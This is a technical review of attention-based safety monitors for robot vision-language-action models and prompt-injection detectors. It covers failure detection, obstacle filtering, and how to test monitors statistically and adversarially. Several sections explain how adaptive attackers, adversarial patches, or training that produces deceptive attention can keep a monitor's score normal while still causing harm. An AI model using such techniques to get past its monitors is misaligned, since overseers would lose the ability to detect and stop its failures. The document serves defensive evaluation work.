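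Consistency between plans may be a weak sign of failure early in a run. When Li, Tan and colleagues limited their comparison to the first five plans, a consistency signal had an AUROC of 0.524. It became useful only after about eight plans and reached 0.70 to 0.79 after about twelve. But their robot carried out each plan in full before making the next. Because the plans never overlapped, the researchers had to compare the last movement of one plan with the first of the next, which is a cruder test than VLA-FAIL's.

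VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instruction, because the robot's hidden states and plans may both look normal. OGAM is designed for this case, since attention on the wrong object raises its on-track cost. VLA-FAIL might detect the jerky movements after a failed grasp that OGAM misses. The two could complement each other, but only a test on the same robot runs would show whether they do.

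In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed the timing problem. Their detector, VLA-TuG, is a small network that reads the robot model's hidden states. They had a language model watch video of each failed run and mark when the failure became apparent. They trained VLA-TuG only on what came before that moment and counted an alarm as a detection only if it came by then.

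Catching a failure in time is much harder than catching it at any point before the recording ends. Podolinsky and colleagues scored detectors by the share of failures caught in time, averaged over all false-alarm rates up to 40%. Guessing would score about 20%. On simulated tasks, VLA-TuG scored 67 to 75% after training on other runs of the same task, and 39 to 48% on new tasks. On a real robot, it scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones, which is barely better than guessing. It still matched or beat every other detector they tested on the robot. Predicting a physical robot's failures on new tasks remains largely unsolved, and no attention monitor has been tested as strictly.

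VLA-TuG also has a more demanding calibration than OGAM. It looks for a threshold that limits false alarms and guarantees a minimum rate of timely detection, both with 90% confidence. If no threshold does both, it reports that none exists. In 14 simulated trials, no threshold qualified in four to seven, depending on the false-alarm limit. When it did find a threshold, the limit always held on familiar tasks, but in only 40 to 86% of trials on new ones. Two conformal methods that control only false alarms stayed within their limits on new tasks in at most 21% of trials. OGAM's calibration is of the same type, so a developer shouldn't expect its 5% target to hold when the robot gets a new kind of task.

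### Attention in a retrained driver

A threshold can also stop working when developers retrain the model, even if its performance hardly changes. In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) studied simulated driving agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximize a numerical reward. They mainly compared two agents with the same architecture and training data. One gained reward for progress and lost it for leaving its route or for violations such as collisions. The other had the same rewards and penalties, plus terms for speed and comfort and a penalty that grew as the time to a collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

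Both agents drove about equally well, with average accuracies of 97.3% and 97.4% for the two types of reward. But they gave different shares of their attention to other road users. These are the averages in the 16 scenarios where attention responded most clearly to risk:

| Agent | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Without proximity penalty | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| With proximity penalty | 3.9% | 6.8% |

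Suppose a developer tunes a danger alarm on the agent with the penalty. A threshold of 5% attention on other road users separates that agent's average in high-risk moments from its average in low-risk ones. On the other agent, even the high-risk average is below 5%, so the alarm would often fail to go off. A monitor for inattention would instead raise too many alerts on that agent. If it required at least 3%, the first agent would pass even on a quiet road, but the second would fail much of the time.

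The difference in resting attention was inconsistent. Of the 26 scenarios with enough calm driving to compare, the agent with the penalty gave more attention to others in 16, by an average of 151%. In the other 10, the gap was absent or reversed. The 151% average excludes these 10 scenarios, so it overstates the typical effect. Some of the percentages are also large because the starting values were tiny, such as a rise from 0.6% to 4.2%.

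Benabdelouahad and colleagues attribute the differences to the reward. That is plausible, but they examined only one trained network for each reward. Attention can vary between copies of a model that differ only in their random starting point, as Wiegreffe and Pinter found in text classifiers. The two agents also drove differently, so they met different situations. Whatever the cause, a monitor can need different thresholds for two equally good drivers.

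Measuring attention relative to each agent's own resting level would remove part of the problem, but it relies on attention changing in the same direction in every agent as danger rises. In one scenario, attention to other road users rose with collision risk in the agent with the penalty (correlation 0.61) and fell in the agent without it (−0.39). Averaged over scenarios, the entropy of attention across object types also rose slightly with risk in the agent with the penalty, because attention shifted from the road towards other vehicles. An alarm triggered by scattered attention could therefore go off when the agent is correctly attending more to other vehicles.

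## Can attention decide which objects a robot must avoid?

The monitors described so far use attention to raise an alarm or halt a system. KNOWS, which Park and colleagues published in June 2026, uses attention to change a robot's movements by letting the gripper touch only the attended object.

### A margin that may only shrink slowly

KNOWS is a filter between the robot model and the arm. The model, π0.5, proposes small movements of the gripper, and KNOWS corrects any that would approach an obstacle too fast. KNOWS uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the limit of safety. For example, if the gripper and a vase were balls with radii of 5 and 4 cm, and their centres were 19 cm apart, h could be the 10 cm gap between them.

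At every step, the filter enforces the rule

h at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × h now

where γ is a fixed fraction. If γ is 0.1, a margin of 10 cm may shrink to 9 cm, then to 8.1 cm, and so on. The gripper can approach the vase, but ever more slowly, and the margin never reaches zero. If some error has already made h negative, the same rule forces the gripper to back away.

The filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the rule. If the model proposes moving 3 cm towards the vase and 2 cm to the side, the filter cuts the movement towards the vase to 1 cm and leaves the sideways movement unchanged. With several obstacles, the movement has to satisfy one such rule for each.

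Few real objects are balls, so KNOWS represents the gripper and each object as an ellipsoid and computes

h = n·(c_R − c_O) − √(nᵀQ_R n) − √(nᵀQ_O n)

Here c_R and c_O are the centres of the gripper and the obstacle, Q_R and Q_O are matrices that describe their shapes, and n is a direction. The first term is the distance between the centres along n, and each square root is how far one ellipsoid extends in that direction. Subtracting the square roots from the first term gives the gap between the ellipsoids along n.

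Park and colleagues call h a "practical safety margin" rather than a formal certificate because they merged two conditions from an earlier method into one. Their caution on this point seems unnecessary. Whenever h is positive, a plane fits between the two ellipsoids, so they can't be touching.

The guarantee also breaks down for other reasons. The filter predicts the next h with a linear approximation, and the separate controller that turns the filter's command into joint movements may not follow it exactly. The rule also has no term for the obstacle's own movement. At a margin of 2 cm, it lets the gripper use up 0.2 cm per step, but a vase moving towards the gripper at 1 cm per step uses up five times as much. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) includes such a term in the general definition of its own robot filter. Finally, KNOWS protects only the gripper, so the elbow or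 upper arm can still knock the vase over.

### How one head picks the target

At the start of a run, an image-segmentation model outlines every movable object, and KNOWS fits an ellipsoid to each one using points from depth cameras. It then keeps each ellipsoid's shape fixed and updates only its position. When the arm hides an object, the filter leaves that object's ellipsoid where it was.

The filter uses one attention head, the third in layer 12. Park and colleagues chose it using four runs, one for each task in a single group, and used exact obstacle positions to keep those runs free of collisions. They picked the head that gave the most attention to the object the robot had to reach, or to the destination once the robot was carrying something. They then used that head for all the other tasks.

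Each time the model plans, the filter recomputes this head's attention from the action tokens to the image patches. In the published formula, the softmax covers only the image patches, so their weights always sum to 1. This excludes any attention sink in the text, but it also magnifies noise whenever the head's attention across all tokens puts almost no weight on the image.

The filter adds up each object's attention share over recent frames and divides it by the object's area to get a density. With invented numbers, the result might be:

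| Object | Attention share | Share of image area | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.24 | 0.02 | 12 |
| Vase | 0.20 | 0.04 | 5 |
| Plate | 0.27 | 0.09 | 3 |

The plate has the largest attention share but the lowest density. The filter treats the object with the highest density as the target if its density exceeds the next highest by at least a set gap. If that gap is 3, the mug's lead of 7 is enough, so the filter exempts the mug and makes the robot avoid the vase and the plate.

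If the mug's density fell to 7 and the vase's rose to 6, the lead would be too small for the filter to exempt anything, and the gripper couldn't reach the mug. If their original densities were swapped instead, the filter would exempt the vase. The gap test would not catch this mistake, because the lead would again be 7 and the test can only catch errors that leave a small lead.

### The unequal cost of a wrong target

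A wrong exemption is more dangerous than an undecided result, though neither matters while the gripper is far from all objects. Requiring a larger gap reduces wrong exemptions but blocks more tasks. Park and colleagues chose the gap by trial and error and do not show how changing it affects either error.

The filter also can't correct a wrong choice immediately. The model plans eight movements at a time, so a new attention reading arrives every 0.4 seconds, and averaging over recent frames makes an error last longer. The moving obstacles in the tests crossed their whole path in 1.5 seconds, less time than four readings take.

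Small objects close to the target are a particular risk because an object's density is the average attention under its outline. If the mug covers two patches, each 1% of the image, with weights of 0.20 and 0.04, its density is 12, as in the table. A spoon in front of the mug that falls entirely within the first patch has a density of 20, so the filter would exempt the spoon and treat the mug as an obstacle.

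The rule also exempts only one object at a time, but a robot putting a mug on a plate has to touch both. A working system therefore needs a separate exemption for whatever the gripper is holding, and the paper does not describe one.

### The object the robot should reach, or the one it is heading for

An attention head that accurately tracks where the arm is going can still be dangerous. If the model mistakenly steers the arm toward the vase, the filter will exempt the vase from avoidance. A head that tracked the object named in the instruction would protect the vase from this error.

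It is unclear which of these the KNOWS head does. In the four runs that Park and colleagues used to choose it, the named object and the object the arm approached were presumably the same. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in simulated tests of π0.5 by swapping the requested object with another. The gripper closed on the requested object in only 42 of 200 runs, and usually went to where that object had stood in training. But in tests that moved an object, attention from its name in the instruction followed it to the new position.

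KNOWS reads attention from action tokens, and that attention can also fail to match the robot's movement. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the action tokens from reading the instruction directly, the number of runs that reached the moved object rose from 29 to 64, but the action tokens' attention to that object hardly changed. Both numbers come from a stricter count than the one that gave 42.

This attention also weakened with distance from the gripper. Zhang and colleagues did not test the KNOWS head, but if it behaves the same way, a vase could score highly just because the gripper is close to it, and the filter would stop protecting it when a collision was most likely. *VLA-Trace* (2026) provides some related evidence. In both π0.5 and OpenVLA, high-attention regions matched the robot and the object together better than the object alone. But attention also moved from the stove to the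 moka pot as a two-part task progressed, which is what a filter like KNOWS needs.

A developer could test what the head tracks by putting the named object in an unfamiliar place and recording which object the filter exempts when the arm goes to the old place.

### Results with still and moving obstacles

Park and colleagues tested KNOWS in simulation on SafeLIBERO, a set of kitchen and tabletop tasks with added obstacles. They compared it with a filter that receives the obstacle's true position and shape at the start and never updates them. These are the percentages of runs with a collision, with the fixed filter first and KNOWS second:

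| Task group | Still obstacle near the target | Still obstacle in the path | Moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 26.0 / 32.5 | 34.5 / 27.0 | 62.0 / 29.0 |
| Object | 4.0 / 6.5 | 11.0 / 17.5 | 50.0 / 14.0 |
| Goal | 9.0 / 10.0 | 36.0 / 41.0 | 90.5 / 30.5 |
| Long | 32.0 / 45.5 | 14.0 / 39.5 | 80.5 / 34.0 |
| Average | 17.8 / 23.6 | 23.9 / 31.3 | 70.8 / 26.9 |

Without any filter, the robot collided in 82% of runs with still obstacles and 76% of runs with moving ones, so KNOWS prevents most collisions. With moving obstacles, the robot using KNOWS completed about as many tasks as the unfiltered robot (69%). It completed 56% of tasks without a collision, compared with 21% for the unfiltered robot and 26% for the robot using the fixed filter.

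With still obstacles, KNOWS did worse than the fixed filter in seven of eight comparisons. Several of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but the two in the Long group are not. Long tasks have several stages, and the target changes partway through, so reading attention should help most there. Yet KNOWS had its worst result on one of them, with collisions in 45.5% of runs. Attention may not be the cause, because long tasks also give the robot more time to hit something and the tracker more time to lose an object.

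Colliding in more than a quarter of runs is far too often for a robot that works near people or fragile objects. But the benchmark is designed to make collisions likely, so the rate in an ordinary kitchen could be much lower.

### Attention errors or tracking errors?

Park and colleagues do not separate the two. They attribute the remaining collisions to unprotected parts of the arm, errors in the object outlines and tracks, and inexact control. They do not list a misread target as a cause or report how often the exempted object was the right one, although they could have measured this in the simulator.

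The large gain with moving obstacles is mostly evidence that tracking helps. The fixed filter is set to avoid the correct object, but it keeps avoiding that object's old position. A filter that identified the obstacle once and then tracked it would probably achieve much of the same gain without using attention.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes such a filter. A vision-language model names the hazard at the start of a run, a detector finds it, and a simple image-tracking method follows it. Across six conditions, five with a moving hazard and one with a stationary hazard, the collision rate fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. The obstacles moved differently from those in the KNOWS tests, so the similar final collision rates don't prove that the filters are equally good.

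Agarwal also replaced parts of the system with exact information from the simulator, in tests where the hazard moved 30 cm. With the complete filter, the robot collided in 22.4% of runs. Supplying the hazard's true motion reduced this to 20.2%, and supplying its exact shape as well reduced it to 18.4%. Most of the collisions therefore persisted even with exact information about the hazard's motion and shape.

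The same method would work for KNOWS. The developer would run KNOWS with the true target and true positions, then with the true target and tracked positions, and then with the target from attention and tracked positions. Subtracting the second collision rate from the third would give the increase caused by reading the target from attention.

Some of the collisions that KNOWS did not prevent probably had other causes. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, protecting the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper lowered the collision rate from 31.3% to 25.2%. Wilkinson and colleagues found a larger effect from protecting the object in the gripper, which raised the share of runs without a collision from 76.7% to 91.2%.

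### Asking a separate model instead

The usual alternative is to have a vision-language model identify the obstacle. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SafeLIBERO and a filter of this type, AEGIS. AEGIS sends the model the instruction and a camera image and prompts it to name the one object most likely to get in the robot's way. A detector locates that object, and a barrier function keeps the gripper away from it. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to wrongly identified obstacles and to errors in locating or measuring them.

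AEGIS leaves the real hazard unprotected if the model names the wrong object, and KNOWS does the same if it exempts the wrong one. However, AEGIS protects only the named object, whereas KNOWS protects everything except the exempted one, which would be nine objects on a table of ten. This favours KNOWS in a cluttered kitchen, but it barely affects scores on SafeLIBERO because each scene has one designated obstacle.

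A filter can protect nearly everything without using attention, however. The one that Wilkinson and colleagues built treats all occupied space as an obstacle, except for the targets in the task description. Here is how the four filters compare with still obstacles, all with π0.5 as the robot model:

| Filter | What it avoids | What it protects | Collisions without it | Collisions with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
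| KNOWS | Everything but the attended object | Gripper | 82% | 27% |
| AEGIS | One named object | Gripper | 83% | 31% |
| Agarwal's filter | One named object | Gripper, wrist and forearm | 83% | 27% |
| VLPSA | Everything but the task's targets | Whole arm and held object | 77% | 9% |

Each study counted collisions differently, and VLPSA had noiseless perception from the simulator, so small differences between the results mean little. VLPSA completed only 55.5% of the tasks, compared with 68.1% for AEGIS under the same conditions. Some failures occurred when the robot model tried to pick up an object that the filter protected. Failing the task is safer than touching the protected object, which a filter that exempted whatever the robot was heading for would have allowed.

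Developers can also build the barrier into how the robot model generates actions. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports that a model guided this way avoided collisions in 82.8% of SafeLIBERO runs and completed 81.6% of the tasks. This method doesn't read attention either.

The main argument for attention is speed. On the laptop processor that Agarwal used, the vision-language model took 1,146 milliseconds to name the hazard and the detector took 458, so together they would take 32 control steps. Reading the attention head in KNOWS takes 0.8 milliseconds, though on a workstation with two powerful graphics cards.

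Matching the attention to the objects adds another 9.4 milliseconds, so using attention takes about a fifth of the filter's 49 milliseconds. That total excludes the robot model, which needs 243 milliseconds to plan eight movements, or about 30 per step. If the two ran one after the other, each step would take around 80 milliseconds, too long for the robot's rate of 20 steps a second. The robot can keep that rate only if the model plans the next movements while the filter is still working on the current ones.

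A slow identification is acceptable if it happens only once. Agarwal's tracker takes 3.1 milliseconds and runs at every fifth step, but the name of the hazard rarely has to change. The vision-language model named the wrong object in 6 of 624 runs, and the overall collision rate was the same as with a corrected description. However, each of those six errors lasted the whole run, and an attention-based filter might recover at its next reading.

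Attention has a clearer advantage when a hand or a new object enters the scene, or when the target changes midway. Even then, the vision-language model doesn't have to run at every step. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes systems that pair a fast barrier loop with a slower loop in which a vision-language model checks the scene about once a second.

The two approaches could also work together. The filter could exempt an object only if it had the most attention and the instruction called for the robot to touch it. The vase would stay protected if it mistakenly got the most attention, unless the instruction called for touching it. The robot would stop more often. Park and colleagues did not test this combination.

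### Other controllers that use attention

A few other robot systems from 2025 and 2026 use attention as an input, but none of them uses it to decide which objects the robot no longer has to avoid.

In Jeong and colleagues' navigation system, the attention alarm switches control to a small policy that drives the robot back to its last good position. That policy uses laser distance measurements to avoid obstacles, so a false alarm causes a detour but doesn't remove protection against collisions. In simulated obstacle courses, the robot reached its goal in 87.3% of runs and collided in 10.6%. The robot model keeps its old internal state after the return, so it may repeat the same mistake.

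Two systems use attention to improve task performance. *ATA* (2026) turns the robot model's attention map into a mask that highlights some parts of the camera image and dims others before the model processes the image again. If attention is on the wrong object, the mask may hide the evidence needed to correct the mistake. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) uses the attention between planned actions to decide how many of them to carry out before planning again. An error in that number could leave the robot following an outdated plan, which would matter most when something nearby is moving.

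*AttentionSwarm* (2025) puts an attention network inside the control barrier function for a pair of small drones that fly around a moving obstacle. This network is trained for collision avoidance, whereas KNOWS uses an attention head from a robot model trained to do tasks. That head needs no extra training, but the model's training never rewarded it for identifying the target correctly.

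## Can attention signals be manipulated, and how should a system be tested for it?

An attention signal can mislead a safety system in three ways. A developer can train the model to produce misleading weights, an attacker can add something to the model's input that shifts them, or ordinary training can unintentionally make the signal less informative.

### Training that breaks the signal

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues trained models to produce misleading attention weights with little loss of accuracy. These models computed the misleading weights themselves, whereas Jain and Wallace had fitted their alternative weights after training.

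A company has little reason to deceive its own monitor, but the result also matters to honest developers, because the models kept using certain words after training had pushed attention away from them. In some models, the information had moved to neighbouring positions before reaching the attention layer. In others, the vectors multiplied by the low weights had grown longer, which offset those weights. Which of these happened could vary even between models that differed only in their random starting point. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, would reveal the longer vectors but not the information that had moved.

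Pruthi and colleagues concluded that attention gives insight into a model only if you know what the model was trained to do. Developers can unintentionally favour misleading attention patterns, for example by penalising a robot for setting off its monitor or by choosing the version of a model that raises the fewest alarms.

Suppose a robot fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and its attention strays in 80 of those failures, so the monitor catches 80 and misses 20. The developer then adds a penalty for alarms and retrains the robot. If retraining corrects 40 of the 80 detected failures and the other 40 still occur but with normal-looking attention, total failures drop from 100 to 60, but undetected failures rise from 20 to 60. The developer would see fewer failures and no alarms, and could easily miss that the monitor had stopped working.

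Some experimental evidence suggests that normal-looking attention is a poor training target on its own. In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) trained the robot model OpenVLA to keep its attention close to that of an unattacked copy, even with a disruptive printed patch in view. With this objective alone, the model still failed in 54% of simulated runs under attack, and its failure rate without an attack rose from 23% to 34%. Adding objectives for the visual features, the local geometry and the movement of attention over time reduced failures to 26% under attack and 23% without one. Attention was still important, since removing only the main attention objective from this combination raised failures under attack to 88%. The paper does not report how closely the attention-only version matched the unattacked copy's attention, so incomplete training may explain some of its failures.

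The safest policy is to keep a monitor's score out of both training and model selection. A developer who trains on attention should monitor a different signal, or at least retest the monitor on runs known to fail.

### Why one object can capture the attention

Softmax makes attention vulnerable to anything that scores unusually high. If one key among 100 has a score of 8 and the other 99 have a score of 0, that key gets e⁸ / (e⁸ + 99), or about 97% of the weight. With a score of 4, it would get only 36%. An attacker who can raise one score enough therefore takes weight from every other position without changing any of them.

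In 2022, Lovisotto and colleagues showed that small patches could draw a transformer's attention and cause it to misclassify images. Some newer object detectors use deformable attention, where each query reads only a few sampled positions, so a single patch can't capture every query. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes later attacks that also work on this design, and introduces one that needs no visible patch. In *Manipulating the Mind’s Eye*, Zheng, Li and Liu (2026) showed that barely visible changes to an image can make a vision transformer give a wrong answer along with an attention map that appears to justify it.

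Concentrated attention may also be easier to attack. *PatchGuard* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for this, and reports that a model was less vulnerable on medical images for which its attention was more spread out. However, the images compared may also differ in other ways that affect vulnerability. If the argument holds, it is a problem for attention monitors, because designers often look for heads that focus tightly on one object.

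The harm a captured head does depends on how the system uses it. In the earlier KNOWS filter example, the mug had an attention density of 12 and the vase 5, so the filter let the gripper touch only the mug. If a sticker raised the vase's share of attention from 0.20 to 0.80, the vase's density would rise to 20 and the mug's would fall to 3. The filter would then let the gripper touch the vase but not the mug.

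The OGAM monitor would probably do better against a sticker on the table. The sticker would draw attention away from the named objects, the on-track cost would rise, and the monitor would stop the robot. But an attacker may want the robot to stop, for example to shut down a warehouse. To cause a collision, the attacker would need a subtler change that misdirects the arm while keeping the shares of attention close to normal.

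### Printed patches and robots

Yin and Zhang also measured how well robot models withstand patches. The table shows OpenVLA's average failure rates in simulation, in percent. The earlier defence and one of the attacks come from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* by Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025). Their defence trains the model to keep its visual features stable.

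| Version of OpenVLA | No patch | Random patch | Patch against visual features | Patch against attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.2 | 49.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Earlier defence | 26.5 | 27.2 | 66.8 | 96.6 |
| Yin and Zhang's defence | 23.3 | 24.1 | 25.7 | 25.9 |

A random patch alone doubled the original model's failures, so a test needs a random-patch control to separate the effect of optimising the patch from the harm any patch could cause. The optimised patches did far more damage, even when small. The undefended model failed in 70 to 80% of runs with a patch covering 2% of the camera image, and in every run with one covering 5%. In an image divided into 196 patches, those areas equal about 4 and 10 image patches.

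On a physical arm, a patch also cut the success rate from 71.6% to 23.0%, over 500 trials per condition. The earlier defence raised it to 40.6%, and Yin and Zhang's defence raised it to 67.4%. Their defence changes only the training, so it adds no computation when the robot runs.

The earlier defence shows how misleading a narrow test can be. It looks useful against random patches and mediocre against the attack it was built for, but it is nearly worthless against a patch that targets attention. Yin and Zhang ran a much better test by re-optimising their attention patch against their own defended model. But the patch still mainly targeted attention, which the defence had strengthened, and they do not describe re-optimising the other attacks. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a similar defence the same way, with a new patch but the same objective. An attacker who looked for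 a different weakness might do better against both defences.

Defences for image recognition have not solved the problem either. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) describes a transformer that filters out suspicious regions. It classified 79.8% of ordinary images correctly, but only 46.3% when four adversarial patches each covered 1% of the image. That was better than the other defences tested, many of which assume a single patch.

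All these defences protect the model. They leave open whether a monitor that reads the model's attention would notice the attack.

### Monitors against attackers who know about them

Few tests of attention monitors include an adaptive attacker, who knows about the monitor and tries to keep its score normal while still causing harm.

Qin and colleagues tested their prompt-injection detector, BASIS, against an attacker with access to its scores. They tried two methods of searching for an attack against each of the detector's two probes, which made four settings. These tests covered one model, Qwen3-8B, on one task, with 50 attacks in each setting. Among ordinary attacks, 0.6% succeeded and got past BASIS, compared with 24% in the worst of the four settings. In the other three, BASIS blocked every attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

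The success rate averages only 6% over the four settings, but an attacker would use the method that works. The samples are also small. For 12 successes in 50 attempts, a 95% interval runs from about 14% to 37%, and zero successes in 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

BASIS blocks a message only if both probes raise an alarm, so an attacker needs to fool only one of them. Requiring both alarms reduces needless blocks, and a developer has to decide whether that is worth the extra exposure to attack. In these tests, attacks on the probe that detects injections never got through, but attacks on the probe that predicts obedience sometimes did.

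Other injection detectors have less evidence of this kind. Gupta and Tembey never gave their attacker the detectors' scores, though they recommend tests in which the attacker has them. Kawasaki and Lee used existing collections of attacks. One of these, LLMail-Inject, came from a contest with adaptive attackers, but a recorded attack can't adapt to a new detector. The main tests of AlignSentinel had no adaptive attacker either.

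In robotics, the main tests of OGAM and KNOWS did not include an attacker. The largest gap is the lack of a test in which an attacker optimises one patch to defeat both the robot and its attention monitor. Until someone runs that test, good results on accidental failures are weak evidence of how well a monitor would detect deliberate ones.

### Is attention worse than other signals?

Every learned signal can be attacked, so the useful comparison is between attention and the signals a developer could use instead.

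*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports part of this comparison on robots. ARMOR checks for unusual attention patterns in a vision transformer. Deep kNN measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of normal images. The paper's own detector, VPC, compares the robot's position estimated from the model's visual features with its position measured by the joint sensors. The paper also tests a "phantom" attack that adds a second robot arm to the scene. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the attacks and four groups of tasks, followed by the lowest value for any one attack and group.

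| Model and attack | ARMOR | Deep kNN | VPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, seven patches | 0.89 / 0.56 | 0.97 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| OpenVLA, phantom arm | 0.51 / 0.43 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.97 / 0.91 |
| π0, three patches | 0.62 / 0.37 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.96 |
| π0, phantom arm | 0.48 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.95 / 0.92 |

Attention did worse than internal features in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and attack. Two of the three patches barely harmed π0 on some tasks, which may be why its attention looked normal. That explanation doesn't work for the phantom arm, which cut π0's success rate from 85–95% to 25–61% while ARMOR did no better than guessing. ARMOR was designed for image classifiers, though, so a monitor like OGAM, which tracks named objects over time, might do better.

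The table doesn't show whether ARMOR or Deep kNN is harder to fool, because these attackers weren't trying to evade either one. For prompt injection, *PIShield* (2025) reports that a hidden-state probe kept a low miss rate on four benchmarks under adaptive attacks. The worst result for BASIS seems weaker, but it came from different attacks and data. Attention had some advantages over hidden-state probes in tests by Gupta and Tembey and by Kawasaki and Lee, but neither study let attackers adapt to the detectors. Nobody has shown that either signal is generally more secure than the other.

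The 24% result for BASIS shows that some attacks work and stay hidden. Hiding the shift in attention may still weaken an attack, because an injected instruction can reach the reply only through attention. That is a plausible argument for attention as a signal, but information can travel indirectly through other tokens, much as it did in the models that Pruthi and colleagues trained.

VPC has a more basic advantage, because a printed patch can't change the readings from the joint sensors. Wang and colleagues tested one type of attack on one group of tasks, giving the attacker full knowledge of VPC, and found that patches that evaded detection did little more damage than random noise. VPC can miss a patch that disguises the target object but doesn't change how the robot looks, so it does not replace a monitor that tracks objects.

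Checks on the output can have the same advantage. A rule that payments above a certain amount need the user's approval works however persuasive the injected text is, provided the attacker can't change the rule or imitate the approval. MELON, an output check described by Kawasaki and Lee, is less independent because it still relies on a model that reads the attacker's text. It repeats each step of an agent with the user's request hidden and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool call anyway. Repeating the steps also doubles the computation.

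Attention is a weaker safeguard than a separate sensor or a fixed rule because it comes from the same input that the attacker has tampered with, though it is not uniquely easy to attack.

### Planning an adversarial test

A test has to begin with a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows and can change. For an email agent, the attacker might control the text of a message but not the user's request or the labels that separate the two. For a robot, the attacker might be able to put a sticker on a table but not alter the camera's software. If suppliers or contractors can change the training data, the threat model should include them.

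Tests should allow for an attacker who knows something about the model. Wang and colleagues optimised patches on one group of simulated tasks, and the patches cut OpenVLA's success rate on three other groups from 53–73% to 10% or less. Many robot companies start from the same public models, so an attacker can prepare a patch without access to a company's own version. At least one test should give the attacker full access to the model and the monitor. Tests with less access can then show how much protection secrecy adds, if any.

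For robots, the plan also needs physical limits on the size and position of the patch, the distance and angle of the camera, and the lighting. Stating the patch's size in centimetres is not enough, because the share of the image it covers falls with the square of its distance from the camera. A patch that covers 2% of the image at half a metre covers only 0.5% at one metre. Every condition needs controls with no patch and with a random patch of the same size. The plan should also include harmless changes in light and background, since a monitor that raises an alarm at ordinary changes is not useful. VPC's AUROC stayed at 0.905 or higher under changes of this kind.

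Testers must let the attacker adapt. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) points out that static benchmarks test a defence only against a fixed set of attacks, and trains a new attacker for each model instead. For an attention monitor, the attacker should try to cause harm while keeping the monitor's score normal. Testers should use more than one search method and more than one objective, because a failed search may only mean that the method was poor. In the BASIS tests, the two search methods gave very different results against the same probe. Testers should let the attacker adapt again whenever the developer changes the model, the monitor or a threshold.

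Tests should also include an attacker who only wants to cause false stops, because a robot is useless if anyone can trigger its monitor with a sticker.

Test results should report the average, the worst case and the number of attempts. The worst case matters because an attacker who can choose the task will choose one where the system performs worst. On one of the patches in the OpenVLA tests, ARMOR had an average AUROC of 0.85 but only 0.56 on the hardest group of tasks.

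Finally, the test should score the policy (the model that chooses the actions), the monitor, and the two together. In the worst setting for BASIS, these scores were:

- **Policy alone:** the model obeyed 90% of the attacks.
- **Monitor alone:** BASIS blocked 73% of the attacks that the model obeyed.
- **Both together:** 24% of all attacks succeeded without being blocked.

The combined figure is the closest to the actual risk, but it can't show whether the protection comes from the model or the monitor. A model that is unaffected by nearly every attack would give a good combined score even with a useless monitor. The combined test also has to count completed tasks, because a monitor that blocks everything would score well with any model. In a small test on a physical arm, Wang and colleagues found that the robot completed 5 of 20 attacked runs without VPC. With VPC, the system detected all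 20 attacks, but the robot completed only 16 of the runs.

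## How much testing would a safety role require?

Adversarial tests can reveal how a monitor fails, but a safety role also requires evidence of how often it fails. "Trustworthy enough" is too vague to test, so a developer has to replace it with a claim that includes a number and the conditions it covers. The claim depends on what the attention signal does, as in these examples:

| Use of attention | Claim | Evidence for 95% confidence |
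|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Catches at least 90% of failures while the operator can still act | 29 failures, all caught in time |
| Automatic stop | Misses fewer than 1% of failures | 299 failures, all stopped in time |
| Control input with no backup | Causes less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours | 30 million hours without one |

An alarm or an automatic stop also needs a limit on false alarms per hour.

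### How many failures are enough?

If a monitor misses a share p of failures, and the failures are independent, it has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of catching n in a row. The highest miss rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is about 3/n when n is large.

OGAM caught all 11 failures of the robot model π0.5, but a monitor that catches only 76% of failures would still catch 11 out of 11 about one time in twenty. At 95% confidence, this result therefore supports a detection rate of at least 76%. OGAM caught a smaller share of OpenVLA's failures, 58 of 67, but the larger sample supports a slightly higher minimum of 78%.

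A common shortcut for estimating sampling error hides this problem. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) measures how often a car's camera system makes errors in different weather and light, then adds a margin for sampling error. The margin is proportional to √(γ(1 − γ)/n), where γ is the measured error rate and n is the sample size. If the system made no errors, the margin is zero, even for a sample of 11. A developer who has seen no errors should use the exact calculation instead.

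Showing that an attention signal misses fewer than 1% of failures requires testing it on 299 failures with no misses, or 473 with one. If a robot fails in 1% of its 20-second runs, it needs about 30,000 runs, or 166 hours of operation, to produce 299 failures. A company could do that much testing. Harder tasks would produce failures faster, but perhaps not the kinds that occur in normal use.

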